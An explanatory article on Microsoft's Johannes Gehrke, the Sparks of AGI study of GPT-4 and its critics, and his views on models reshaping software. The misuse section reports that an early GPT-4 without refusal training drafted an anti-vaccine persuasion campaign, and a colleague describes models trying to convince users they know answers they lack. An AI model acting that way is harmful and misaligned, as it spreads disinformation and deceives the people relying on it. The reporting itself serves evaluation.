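# Johannes Gehrke's public statements on large language models and the course of AI

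## Who is Johannes Gehrke, and where has he spoken about large models?

Johannes Gehrke is a computer scientist and Technical Fellow at Microsoft, one of the company's most senior ranks for engineers. His field is database systems, the software that stores and queries large collections of records, and he came to artificial intelligence (AI) from that field. From 2020 to 2023 he directed Microsoft Research Redmond, the lab at the company's headquarters near Seattle. In March 2023 he and thirteen Microsoft colleagues, led by Sébastien Bubeck, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (the Sparks paper), a study of OpenAI's model GPT-4 that started a long argument about how close such systems had come to general intelligence.

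Gehrke does not regularly comment on AI in public. His known statements on large models come from a few talks, an interview, a podcast series in which he asks the questions, and two documents he signed with many others. For two of the talks, only abstracts a few lines long are available.

### From databases to the Copilots

Gehrke studied computer science in Karlsruhe in the early 1990s, took a master's degree at the University of Texas at Austin and finished his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in 1999, with a thesis on data mining, the search for patterns in large data sets. He was on the Cornell faculty from 1999 to 2015. Many programmers know him from *Database Management Systems*, a textbook he wrote with his doctoral adviser, Raghu Ramakrishnan, that is used at universities around the world. His research on data privacy led to a new version of OnTheMap, a US Census Bureau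 service, with a mathematical guarantee limiting how much the published figures can reveal about any one person.

He also worked in industry for much of this time. From 2005 to 2008 he was chief scientist of FAST Search and Transfer, a Norwegian search company that Microsoft bought in 2008, and in 2013 he moved into Microsoft's product groups, two years before he left Cornell. In its profile of him, Microsoft credits him with designing and building the Office Graph, a map of the links between the people, documents and messages in an organisation, and Delve, an application based on it. It also credits him with the messaging service inside Teams, its program for chat and video meetings, and with Teams features that rely on neural networks, such as one that removes background noise from calls.

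Gehrke was putting neural networks into a mass-market product before he ran a research laboratory, and he continued to do so while running it. The speaker biography that MIT Technology Review published for a 2022 conference lists him as lab director in Redmond and also as chief technology officer and head of machine learning for the Intelligent Communications and Conversations Cloud, the system behind Teams. When he talks about models changing how people build software, he is speaking as someone who has had to ship and maintain such software. He was also working for a company that sells large models when he made each of the statements about them discussed here.

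After he gave up the laboratory in 2023, he worked on models and infrastructure for Microsoft's AI assistants, the Copilots, and kept his machine-learning post for Teams. These duties are listed in a profile from October 2024 and may well have changed since.

### What a large language model is

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

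Training adjusts the model's numbers. A program feeds the model part of a real document and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program then changes all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Developers repeat this over an enormous quantity of writing and code. Afterwards they usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it answers a question instead of continuing it. To write a reply, the model picks one token using its probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text.

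Hinrich Schütze, a German computational linguist, gave journalists a similar explanation of the method at a Science Media Center briefing on 23 March 2023 (Science Media Center, 2023). He said that the idea of always predicting the next word was about fifty years old, but the scale had changed. He also called the task "AI complete", meaning that a system able to do it could do almost anything in AI.

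That last claim is why anyone expects general abilities to come out of such a narrow exercise, and it is easy to read too much into it. A model probably does need something like a grasp of a proof to predict its next line reliably. But the penalty is an average over all the training text, most of which is not proofs, so a model can lower it a long way while still doing badly on the hard passages. The Sparks paper set out to test things like how well GPT-4 could handle those passages.

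The sources use two terms that are broader than "LLM". Microsoft's *AI Explainer*, a video introduction to the subject, uses "foundation model" for any large model trained on massive amounts of data that can then serve many purposes. An LLM is a foundation model that works on language. "Large-scale AI", Gehrke's own phrase in 2022, is looser and can include models of images or molecules, so his remarks about large-scale AI may not be about LLMs in particular.

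### GPT-4 and Microsoft's early access

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It succeeded the models that ChatGPT had used since its launch the previous November, and was the strongest LLM then open to the public. Microsoft (2023) listed two versions in slides dated a week after the release. The larger could take in 32,768 tokens at once, or about 50 pages of text. The slides had no details yet on when customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would get the model.

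Some Microsoft researchers had been using GPT-4 for months by then. Microsoft had been investing in OpenAI since 2019, OpenAI trained its models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft was building those models into its own products. Its search engine Bing was running on GPT-4 in February 2023, before OpenAI announced the model under that name. Bubeck, Gehrke and their co-authors received an early version while OpenAI was still developing it, so they could publish a very long study about a week after the release. Early access gave them a head start that almost no outside academic had, but it also meant that the best-known early assessment of GPT-4 came from employees of OpenAI's largest commercial partner.

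### The public record, in order of date

All the talks, panels and interviews found in English or German in which Gehrke gives his own views on this subject took place before GPT-4 came out. The sources after March 2023 are the Sparks paper, the podcast series and a report by database researchers, and he is not the sole or main voice in any of them. This leaves an awkward gap, because his views on GPT-4 would be of particular interest.

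The earliest item is an interview of 17 July 2019, episode 83 of the Microsoft Research podcast. It covered the future of office work, with Teams as the main example. The interview came a year before GPT-3, the model that first drew wide attention to LLMs, so it is useful mainly as a baseline for how Gehrke thought about AI in software when that meant noise suppression and suggestions for whom to contact.

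On 15 November 2021 he gave an online talk on Software 2.0, a name for software in which trained models supplement or replace code written by hand. *Database Systems 2.0* (2021), a notice from RPTU, the university in Kaiserslautern, identifies it as a talk of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, with Peter Druschel as host. A sister body, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, also listed the talk in its calendar, but the RPTU notice is fuller and gives the actual title. Both carry the same two-sentence abstract, which claims that Software 2.0 is changing how people develop, deploy and maintain software, and says the talk will cover the challenges and opportunities for database systems. His account of those does not survive in print.

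There is a fuller record of his appearance at MIT Technology Review's Future Compute conference in 2022. *MIT Technology Review’s Future Compute Conference 2022* (Strong and Gehrke, 2022) includes a video excerpt of the talk, a short written summary, and a list of chapters, one of them on large-scale models and the future of software development. The summary is in the third person and seems to have been written by Microsoft staff, so only the video counts as Gehrke's own words.

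Gehrke is also tagged in *Plenary*, an entry in the online video catalogue Let's Play Index, along with Antony Rowstron, Dongmei Zhang and Mark Russinovich. The entry is for a session on "planet-scale computing", apparently from the Microsoft Research Summit of October 2022. A tag does not establish that he spoke, let alone about language models, and the later argument does not rely on it.

Gehrke almost certainly gave his Samsung AI Forum talk in 2022, before GPT-4, although the web address of its abstract, Samsung Research's *Efficient, large scale AI*, contains the year 2024. A 2024 date would make the talk his only known solo statement from the GPT-4 period. However, the forum's programme, Samsung Research's *Samsung AI Forum 2022* (2022), lists a talk by Gehrke with the same title and in the same slot ("Invited Speech 2") at 10:50 a.m. on 9 November 2022 in Seoul. The biography under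 the abstract describes him as lab director, a post he left in 2023. Samsung (2022) also announced the talk in advance in a press release, which the company's newsroom index dates to 18 October 2022. The most likely explanation for the address is that someone reorganised the website later.

Gehrke spoke in Seoul three weeks before ChatGPT was released and four months before GPT-4 was. He may have known more than his audience, because OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and people at Microsoft were among the first outsiders to try it. It is not on record whether Gehrke had tried it by early November.

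We can only guess what Gehrke said in his 25-minute talk from its three-sentence abstract, which promises to cover what drives large-scale AI and Microsoft's research and applications. According to Samsung's press release, he would explain "the core technology of hyperscale AI", but "hyperscale" is Samsung's word for very large models and does not appear in his abstract. The previous invited speaker that morning, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, discussed whether LLMs are intelligent, and a half-hour panel followed Gehrke's talk. If Gehrke took part in the panel and a recording exists, it would be more useful than the abstract.

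The Sparks paper came next, on 22 March 2023. It is a joint text that Gehrke was willing to put his name to, but we can't tell from it which passages he wrote or would have worded differently.

That autumn he began to host Microsoft Research's *What's Your Story*, a series of conversations with colleagues about their lives and careers. The first of its eight episodes, with the networking researcher Ranveer Chandra, came out on 19 October 2023, and the last, with the model maker Lex Story, on 22 August 2024. The other guests were Desney Tan, Ivan Tashev, Nicole Forsgren, Jacki O'Neill, Weishung Liu and Emre Kiciman. According to the published descriptions, AI is a topic in only two episodes. Forsgren discusses the future of software engineering with AI, and Kiciman discusses his move into causal analysis and large-scale AI. Most of the opinions are the guests', though Gehrke occasionally adds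 his own. His questions can show what interests him, but they are weak evidence of what he believes, particularly in a series that his employer produces.

On the day the first episode came out, a group of senior database researchers began a two-day meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to assess the state of their field. *The Cambridge Report on Database Research* (Ailamaki, Madden and colleagues, 2025) presents the results and lists Gehrke among its 46 authors. The names after the first two are in nearly alphabetical order, so his position doesn't indicate how much he contributed. The report appeared on 15 April 2025, eighteen months after the meeting. Its views on LLMs may therefore date from the original discussion, seven months after GPT-4's release, or from revisions made as late as 2025.

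| Date | Occasion | Gehrke's part | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2019 | Microsoft Research podcast, episode 83 | Interviewee | The interview, in his own words |
| 15 November 2021 | "Database Systems 2.0", online talk, Max Planck Institute for Software Systems | Speaker | Abstract only (two sentences) |
| 2022 | MIT Technology Review's Future Compute conference | Speaker | Video excerpt; summary by others |
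| October 2022 (probably) | Plenary on planet-scale computing, apparently at the Microsoft Research Summit | Unclear | His name among the tags of a video |
| 9 November 2022 | "Efficient, large scale AI", Samsung AI Forum, Seoul | Speaker | Programme entry and abstract only (three sentences) |
| 22 March 2023 | The Sparks paper | One of 14 authors | Joint text |
| 19 October 2023 to 22 August 2024 | "What's Your Story", eight episodes | Host | His questions and remarks; mostly guests' views |
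| 15 April 2025 (meeting 19–20 October 2023) | The Cambridge Report, by Ailamaki and colleagues | One of 46 authors | Joint text |

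## Did Gehrke and his co-authors say that GPT-4 was close to general intelligence?

Gehrke and his co-authors said so only with large qualifications. In the abstract of the Sparks paper, they wrote that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. They called its results in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other fields "strikingly close to human-level performance". In the introduction, however, they denied that GPT-4 came close to being able to do everything a human can do, which is one common definition of AGI, or that it had goals of its own. They gave no date by which a complete version might exist.

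The authors took their definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by 52 academics, mostly psychologists. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The authors used "AGI" to mean a system with these abilities at or above human level. They reported that GPT-4 planned badly and could hardly learn from experience, so it fell well short on two parts of the definition. They based their case on the breadth of its other abilities.

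Gehrke does not seem to have commented publicly on the paper since. Three of his co-authors have, speaking for themselves and not for him: Bubeck; Ece Kamar, then deputy director of Gehrke's laboratory; and Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research.

### How the authors tested GPT-4

Machine-learning researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and keep those questions out of the training data. Gehrke and his co-authors did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so they could not be sure the questions had been kept out. Bubeck gave an example in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded that March. Google's researchers had hidden a code in their BIG-bench test suite to detect whether a model had been trained on its files, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Bubeck also thought most existing tests were too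 easy for GPT-4.

So the authors worked more like psychologists. They invented tasks that they thought nobody had written down before, asked follow-up questions, and judged most of the answers themselves. The early version of GPT-4 they tested handled only text.

The best-known task was to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific documents from shapes and coordinates. The researchers asked three times over about a month, while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved. The last one was crude but had a recognisable body, legs, tail and horn. Bubeck was sure that there was no TikZ unicorn online, and the drawings convinced him that GPT-4 "really understands" what a unicorn is.

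His certainty about the internet is hard to check, and a model could assemble a passable unicorn from code for other animals. A follow-up test is better evidence. The researchers deleted the code that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to turn the picture back into a unicorn, and it did, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Khaleej Times as *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. To put a horn in the right place, the model needed some way of telling from the code which shape was the head. That takes more than recall, although we can't tell from one success how often the model would have failed.

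The programming tests had proper scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021, GPT-4 solved 82% at the first attempt. The earlier OpenAI model text-davinci-003 solved 65%, and Codex, a model specialised in code, solved 39%. GPT-4 might have seen these problems in training, so the authors also collected 100 problems that the practice website LeetCode had posted after 8 October 2022, when the main training was over. The first-attempt results were:

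| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68% | 40% | 11% | 38% |
| text-davinci-003 | 50% | 16% | 0% | 19% |
| Codex | 27% | 12% | 4% | 13% |

GPT-4 doubled its predecessor's score but still failed most of the problems. The authors also noted that LeetCode accepts about 38% of what its human users submit, which made GPT-4 look like an average human programmer. That comparison is weak because, as Hou and Ji (2024) pointed out in *Comparing large language models and human programmers for generating programming code*, the human figure covers every submission ever made, and many of those may be copies of published solutions.

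Hou and Ji also ran their own test on 100 LeetCode problems and found that memory clearly affected the results. GPT-4 solved every problem from before September 2021, the official end of its training data, within five attempts, but did much worse on later ones. Gehrke and his co-authors were therefore right to insist on new problems, and their HumanEval score deserves less trust than their LeetCode scores.

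Gehrke and his co-authors tested GPT-4's reasoning about other people's beliefs by adapting a test from child psychology. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) describes the usual form: Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket can distinguish Sally's false belief from the facts, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Gehrke and his co-authors moved the story to a shared Dropbox folder. Alice saves a photo in one folder, Bob moves it to another, and neither Bob nor Dropbox tells her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the first folder. After further tests with scenes about emotions and intentions, they concluded that GPT-4's theory of mind was very advanced, but acknowledged that their tests did not cover every aspect of the ability. Bubeck went further in the podcast,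 saying he could not really distinguish GPT-4's theory of mind from an adult's.

The Dropbox story has new names and objects, but its plot is decades old, and a model that has read many versions could answer correctly by completing the pattern. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) names the Sparks paper among the studies that rely on the test, and objects that a system may pass it without doing the calculation the test is meant to detect. Changing the plot is one way to check for this. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reprints a version that ChatGPT got wrong, in which Natalie stays in the room while Michal moves her ring from box A to box B. Natalie can see the move, so she will look in box B. ChatGPT was a weaker model than GPT-4, but one correct answer about Alice's photo cannot rule out that GPT-4 used the same shortcut.

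### Where GPT-4 failed, and why

Gehrke and his co-authors also looked for failures, and some of the most instructive were in simple arithmetic. They asked GPT-4 for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, and it answered 88. When they asked it to show its work, it wrote 28 + 64 = 92, and when they pointed to the first answer, it replied that 88 had been a typo.

They then tried 100 random sums of this form. With numbers from 0 to 9, GPT-4 got 58% right. With numbers from 20 to 39 it got 12%, and with numbers from 99 to 199 it got none. But when they told it to write down every intermediate step before answering, it got 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200.

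The reason is that a model that has to give the answer immediately must do two multiplications and an addition in a single pass, with nowhere to note a partial result. If it writes 28 and 64 first, they become part of the text it reads, and only an easy addition remains.

Writing out steps helps less when the first step depends on the last. In another of the authors' puzzles, GPT-4 had to change one number on the left of 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 to make the total 99. A person might notice that the total has to rise by 27, which is three more nines, and change the 4 to a 7, but GPT-4 failed. Bubeck said that on a similar puzzle the model picked a number more or less at random, the guess became part of its text, and it then made further mistakes to justify the guess. The authors found the same weakness when they asked for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order and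 was still grammatical. GPT-4 wrote a first line that made no sense backwards.

They concluded that the lack of planning probably resulted directly from producing one word after another. GPT-4 could do "incremental" tasks, where each piece of text leads to the next, but had trouble with "discontinuous" ones, which need an idea about the whole before the writing starts. They compared GPT-4 to fast, automatic human thought without the slower kind that supervises it. They left open whether a better model of the same type would overcome this or the field needed something other than next-word prediction. Bubeck guessed that next-word prediction might be fine for training but too limiting when the model writes.

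The authors' list of what GPT-4 still lacked went well beyond planning:

- It could not tell reliably when it was guessing, and it made up facts.
- It had no long-term memory, only the text in front of it, about 8,000 tokens.
- It could not update itself or learn continually from new events.
- It could not adapt to a particular person or organisation over time.
- Its explanations did not always match how it had reached an answer.
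- It reproduced human biases and fallacies from its training data.
- Small changes in the wording of a question could change the answer.

Bubeck considered memory and learning the most important. He said GPT-4 would be AGI in capital letters if it had both, but was only "lowercase" AGI without them. Kamar was more cautious about calling GPT-4 AGI, but less worried about what it lacked. In her own episode of Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, she said GPT-4 was "not a planner yet" and that products built on such models did not learn from feedback. She regarded planning and learning from feedback as missing pieces for researchers to invent. Some pieces would be separate from the model, such as a search engine that supplies it with current documents.

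### Misuse, bias and jobs

The authors tested a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests. When they asked it for a campaign to persuade parents not to vaccinate their children, it produced a plan that included which online platforms to use and which emotions to appeal to. They warned that such models could make disinformation cheaper and tailor it to individuals. They also worried about honest use, because GPT-4 mixed errors into fluent and mostly correct text, so in fields such as medicine somebody would have to check everything it wrote. In her interview, Kamar described a related problem that she called manipulation, in which a model without the right answer may try to convince the user that it has one.

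To look for bias, the authors asked GPT-4 to write about people in various occupations and recorded the pronouns it used. Its pronouns reflected the real proportions of men and women in most occupations, often exaggerating the imbalance.

They expected GPT-4's exam results to make people question the value of skills that take years to learn, and they acknowledged the fear that AI would displace skilled workers or lower their standing. They hoped companies would design systems to support professionals instead. They also feared an "AI divide" between people with access to the best models and people without. They did not forecast how many jobs would be lost or when. There is much less on risk from Gehrke alone. The abstract of his 2022 talk, on the Samsung Research website, includes a wish for models that are "responsible and fair and mindful of emerging opportunities and risks".

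### The objections

Many researchers disliked the paper. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told The New York Times that it was an example of big companies using the research paper format for publicity. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that it showed interesting phenomena and then made "some really over-the-top claims". An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, compared the reading of GPT-4 as an early AGI to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, in which people copy the outward form of something and miss what makes it work. Bubeck and Lee told The New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe the model's behaviour and chose the title "Sparks of AGI" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

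The most serious complaint was that outsiders could not repeat the work. Peter Lee, in *Keynote*, a talk at the first Microsoft Research Forum, recalled that his researchers had to study GPT-4 in secret for several weeks, which he called exceptionally unusual for them. The public then got a different version, which Microsoft said was less powerful than the one in the study. The authors' only real answer was to state openly that they had used an early version. The problem affects some results more than others. Hou and Ji tested a public version of GPT-4 on different LeetCode problems, and with five attempts per problem it solved 86% of the easy ones, 58% of the medium ones and 15% of the hard ones, compared with 86%, 60% and 14% in *Sparks*. The programming scores, at least, did not depend on a secret model, but for the unicorn and much of the rest, outsiders have only the authors' word.

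Because the training data was secret, the authors invented new tasks. This approach is reasonable where they could date the task, as with the LeetCode problems, but weaker where they had to rely on their own judgment of what nobody had written before.

Sap also pointed out that the authors had admitted in their introduction that their approach was subjective and informal and might not meet the standards of scientific evaluation. They defended it as a necessary first step. They have a point, since no answer key exists for a good poem or a helpful explanation. But researchers who both choose and judge the examples tend to publish the striking ones. The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could do many surprising things, but not of how reliably it did them. Kamar herself told The New York Times that the behaviours were "not always consistent".

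The definition also drew objections. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna sharply criticized the paper in *Episode 11* (2023) of their podcast, advised listeners to check its citations, and linked to the editorial behind the definition, which a journal had reprinted in 1997. The editorial also makes contested claims about race and IQ, though the paper's argument does not use them. A more general problem is that the definition lists abilities without a way to measure them. The authors conceded that it was vague and incomplete, and mentioned alternatives, including one from the AI researcher François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that standard, a model that could not learn from experience looks much less like an early AGI.

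Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, objected to comparing AI with humans as if they were contestants on a game show. Lee later called the paper "somewhat edgy or even controversial", because his team could not fully explain where the apparent abilities came from. Gehrke and his co-authors had already said that they were describing what GPT-4 did, but did not know why it could do it.

### The same limits in late 2026

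Later models have overcome most of the specific failures. Chollet's definition led to a series of tests called ARC-AGI, and the third, released in March 2026, puts a system into small games without telling it the rules. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. Later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 99.9% for the new model. In the announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that the model had needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Scores also depend on the setup around the model. ARC Prize's figures for the later GPT-6.2 Astra were 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup. A system that cannot explore, form a plan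 and correct it could not reach even the lower scores.

The Sparks paper's arithmetic test had pointed towards the main remedy. Developers now train models to write long working notes before they answer, in which they can try an approach, check it and drop it. Hou and Ji had already found that when GPT-4 could run its code and read the error messages, its five-attempt score rose from 58% to 86% on medium problems and from 15% to 33% on hard ones. So the Sparks paper correctly explained why GPT-4 failed when it had to answer at once, but anyone who took this as a permanent limit on models that write word by word was too pessimistic. The basic design may be changing as well. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, describes GPT-6 Astra as "lightly looped", which usually means that some layers of the network process the same text more than once before the model produces the next token.

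Bubeck said in March 2023 that another limit of GPT-4 was that it could not produce new knowledge, such as a proof of a theorem that humans did not know how to prove. He wondered what it would mean if GPT-5 proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean and no human could follow the proof. He also asked whether such a proof was what mathematicians wanted. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that it is 17 million lines long. Independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the day after its release. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran past 250,000 pages, and he called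 it unreadable, according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Bubeck had said that this kind of discovery would be an unambiguous demonstration.

Tests of false belief have become too easy to be useful. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), GPT-5 and a Claude model got every Sally–Anne question right, including the harder ones about what one character thinks another believes. The test is also so famous that a model might answer from familiarity, an old objection that the study itself raises.

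The gaps still show in ordinary work. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported an average of 65% for the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) put Fable 5.2 at 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra still at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's models improved a great deal between versions. Yet none of the six models in the November test met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks they relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and preferred their own output to better human work. Relying on first attempts and preferring their own output resemble two failures on the 2023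 list, not revising and not knowing when an answer is poor, though the tasks are now much harder.

Memory and continual learning are harder to judge. Current models can take in far more text than GPT-4 could, and assistants can store notes about a user and read them in later sessions, which resolves much of Bubeck's complaint that every conversation started from nothing. But the authors meant learning from experience that changes what the system itself can do, and consulting notes does not do that. Their description of GPT-4 on this point probably still fits most models in use.

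People also disagree about what "AGI" means. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent Space reported that "Greg", apparently OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", meaning it is superb at some things and oddly weak at others. In 2023, Bubeck described GPT-4 similarly, as a system that could solve Olympiad problems and then make a schoolchild's mistake in adding two numbers.

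## How does Gehrke say large models change software?

In the abstract of his 2021 talk, which the Max Planck Institute for Informatics listed, Gehrke defined Software 2.0 as the "augmentation and replacement of traditional code with models, especially deep neural networks". By 2024 he was mostly talking about models that write code for people. The two changes cause different problems. An engineer can read, test and correct code that a model has written, but a neural network that has replaced code is a very long list of numbers, which is much harder to read and correct.

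He had held the first view since at least 2019. In an abstract on *Invited Talks*, the speakers' page of a database meeting that year, he wrote that the industry was in "a big revolution" and was replacing human-written software with machine-learned models. He gave his fullest account in the July 2019 interview, published by Microsoft Research (2019). He said companies used to hire experts in a subject, who put what they knew into code. Now companies had to collect data, which machine-learning experts turned into a model. His group was making this change to Microsoft Teams piece by piece, and he hoped to ship the first results later that year.

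### Noise suppression, with and without rules

Noise suppression in Teams, one of the features in Microsoft's profile of Gehrke, is a good example of what he meant. The software has to remove background noise, such as a fan, from a recording of someone's voice. VentureBeat explained, after interviewing Robert Aichner, who managed the feature, that the traditional method finds a pause in the speech, measures the remaining sound, assumes that this background stays the same, and filters it out.

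Engineers derived the filter mathematically, as the audio researcher Ivan Tashev told Gehrke in a February 2024 episode of *What's Your Story*, the Microsoft Research podcast. They assumed that speech and noise each followed a bell curve, and from that they derived a rule for how much of the sound to keep. The best-known such rule, the Wiener filter, multiplies each band of frequencies by S/(S + N), where S is the estimated power of the speech in that band and N is the power of the noise. If the speech is three times as powerful as the noise, the filter keeps three quarters of the signal. Real speech does not follow a bell curve, but Tashev said that a rule was no longer easy to derive from a more accurate description.

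A rule like this works for fan noise but fails when a dog barks in the middle of a sentence, because the dog was silent during the last pause and the estimate of N does not include the bark.

To train a network instead, engineers mix a clean recording of speech with a recording of noise and give the network the result. They compare its output with the clean original and adjust the network's numbers to shrink the difference, so nobody has to write rules for recognizing a bark. Microsoft (2020) used about 760 hours of speech and 180 hours of noise of 150 types, from typing to snoring. The engineers used their choice of data to control behavior that they would once have controlled with code. They included laughter and crying so that the model would not remove them, and tonal languages so that it would not change the meaning of a word by distorting its pitch.

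The approach spread much as Gehrke had planned. Cutler (2022) said in *Developing Machine Learning Based Speech Enhancement Models for Teams and Skype* that the new noise suppressor was more than seven times better than the old one, though he did not define the measure. By then his team was using the same methods to remove echoes and to hide gaps in the sound caused by lost network data.

### Testing and repairing a model

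Gehrke said in 2019 that engineers who moved from ordinary software to models gave up decades of good tools for dividing a program into modules, testing it, repeating a result and tracking down a fault. The tools for models were immature. Engineers could freeze the environment in which they trained a model, generate test cases with other networks, or try the model out in a simulation, but they had very little to help them find the cause of an error. "Good luck with debugging the deep net!" he said. On a scale from Software 1.0 to 2.0, he put the industry "maybe at 1.5 or 1.6 or so".

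A competition that his colleagues ran the following year shows how misleading a test can be. *The INTERSPEECH 2020 Deep Noise Suppression Challenge* (Reddy, Gopal and colleagues, 2020), which lists Gehrke last of 13 authors, reports how people rated recordings on a five-point scale before and after noise suppression. The usual automatic scores did not match these ratings well enough to replace them. Microsoft's own baseline network raised ratings by 0.17 points on artificially mixed clips without echo and by 0.03 on real recordings, but lowered them by 0.14 on artificial clips with echo. Even the best entry gained more on the artificial clips without echo (0.74) than on real recordings (0.55). Listeners rated four of the 28 entries lower overall than the untreated recordings.

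The likely reason is that in an artificial clip the voice and the noise come from different microphones in different places, whereas on a real call one microphone in one room picks up both. If engineers build the test the same way as the training data, they won't see the problem. In an August 2024 episode from Microsoft Research, Emre Kiciman, another researcher at Microsoft, gave Gehrke a simpler example of an image classifier that may tell cows from camels by the grass or sand in the picture, and fail on a cow on a beach.

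Neural networks are also repaired differently. In a comment under Microsoft's announcement of the feature, one user complained that it made voices sound "slightly robotic" in big, echoing rooms. An engineer could look for the rule responsible in a rule-based program, but the usual remedy with a network is to collect more recordings from such rooms, retrain the model, and check that nothing else has got worse. For this reason, Aichner's team designed Teams to download new models in the background. According to Microsoft (2022), it went through repeated rounds of development and testing before switching the feature on by default, more than two years after announcing it as an option.

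Gehrke raised that kind of risk in 2019, when an interviewer asked what kept him up at night. He talked about keeping the service running around the clock while still changing it, and about noticing when a new version had made something worse. He meant it literally, since he took turns as the manager on call when something broke.

### A job done, or more time in the app?

Someone also has to decide what a model should be good at. Gehrke said in the Microsoft Research interview that customers "hire" Microsoft's products to get a job done, such as finishing a proposal. He said the aim was therefore not to increase the time people spend in the application, "because that's not what you pay us for". He contrasted this with the measures some consumer companies use.

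This is a good principle, and a natural one for a company that sells subscriptions to employers, but it is hard to put into practice because software can easily count clicks but can't easily measure whether a proposal was any good. Gehrke's own example relied on clicks. If a user always skips the first fourteen people in a list of suggested colleagues and picks the fifteenth, the ranking is probably wrong. That inference is sensible, but a click is only a rough sign that the user got what they needed.

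He also admitted that useful features could unsettle people. Some customers wanted to turn off Delve, his earlier application for finding colleagues' documents, even though it used only information they could already see. He concluded that what software "cooks" out of scattered data may disturb people more than the data itself. This concern matters more now that Microsoft's office Copilot can search and summarise a company's messages and documents.

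### Large models in the talks of 2022

By 2022, Gehrke was connecting large models with programming. GitHub Copilot, a Microsoft tool that suggests code while a programmer types, had been available in some form since 2021. The chapter list that Strong and Gehrke published with the video of Gehrke's MIT Technology Review talk includes a chapter of about two minutes titled "Large-scale AI models and the future of software development workflows". He spent about seven minutes on "Human-Centered AI and the Creative Process" and four on Microsoft's approach to responsible AI, and the rest went mostly to agriculture, medicine, climate and molecular simulation. So before GPT-4 he saw large models as changing how people develop software and do creative work, but he gave software no special prominence among the uses. The headings do not show how big a change he expected.

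The Samsung Research abstract of his Seoul talk that November is even less specific about software. He called AI "a defining technology of our time" and wanted responsible, fair models that would transform Microsoft's products. He promised to discuss the drivers of large-scale AI, but the abstract does not list them. Efficiency appears only in the title, "Efficient, large scale AI", but his hope in the last sentence of bringing the benefits of AI "to more people more often" suggests why he cared about it. A large model does a huge number of calculations for each word it produces, and a company cannot put it into everyday products unless each answer is cheap.

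### When models write the code

Gehrke spoke most about AI and programming in February 2024, when he hosted a conversation with Nicole Forsgren, who leads research on developer productivity at Microsoft Research. Several of his questions included his own opinions. He called AI a "sea change" and said it was clearly changing how people write code.

Gehrke described how AI would spread through software development in terms of two loops. As Forsgren explained them, the inner loop is the writing, building and debugging that a programmer does on their own screen. The outer loop is everything needed to get the code into use and keep it running, including further tests, release and operation. Gehrke compared the inner loop to practising alone with a football and the outer loop to working out strategy with the team. He said in early 2024 that AI was changing the innermost part and would "probably"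 spread through both loops. He pointed to the Sparks paper, in which GPT-4 wrote an application of close to a thousand lines, although it also failed most of the new LeetCode problems in that paper.

Gehrke raised the possibility, without giving a date, that "maybe in the future" code would become a low-level layer, as assembly is today. Assembly is a readable form of the processor's instructions. Programmers once wrote a lot of it, but now they write in higher-level languages, and a program called a compiler translates their work. Gehrke said that very few people still tune things like database locks in assembly. He asked Forsgren what the next level up would be, and whether it would be ordinary language.

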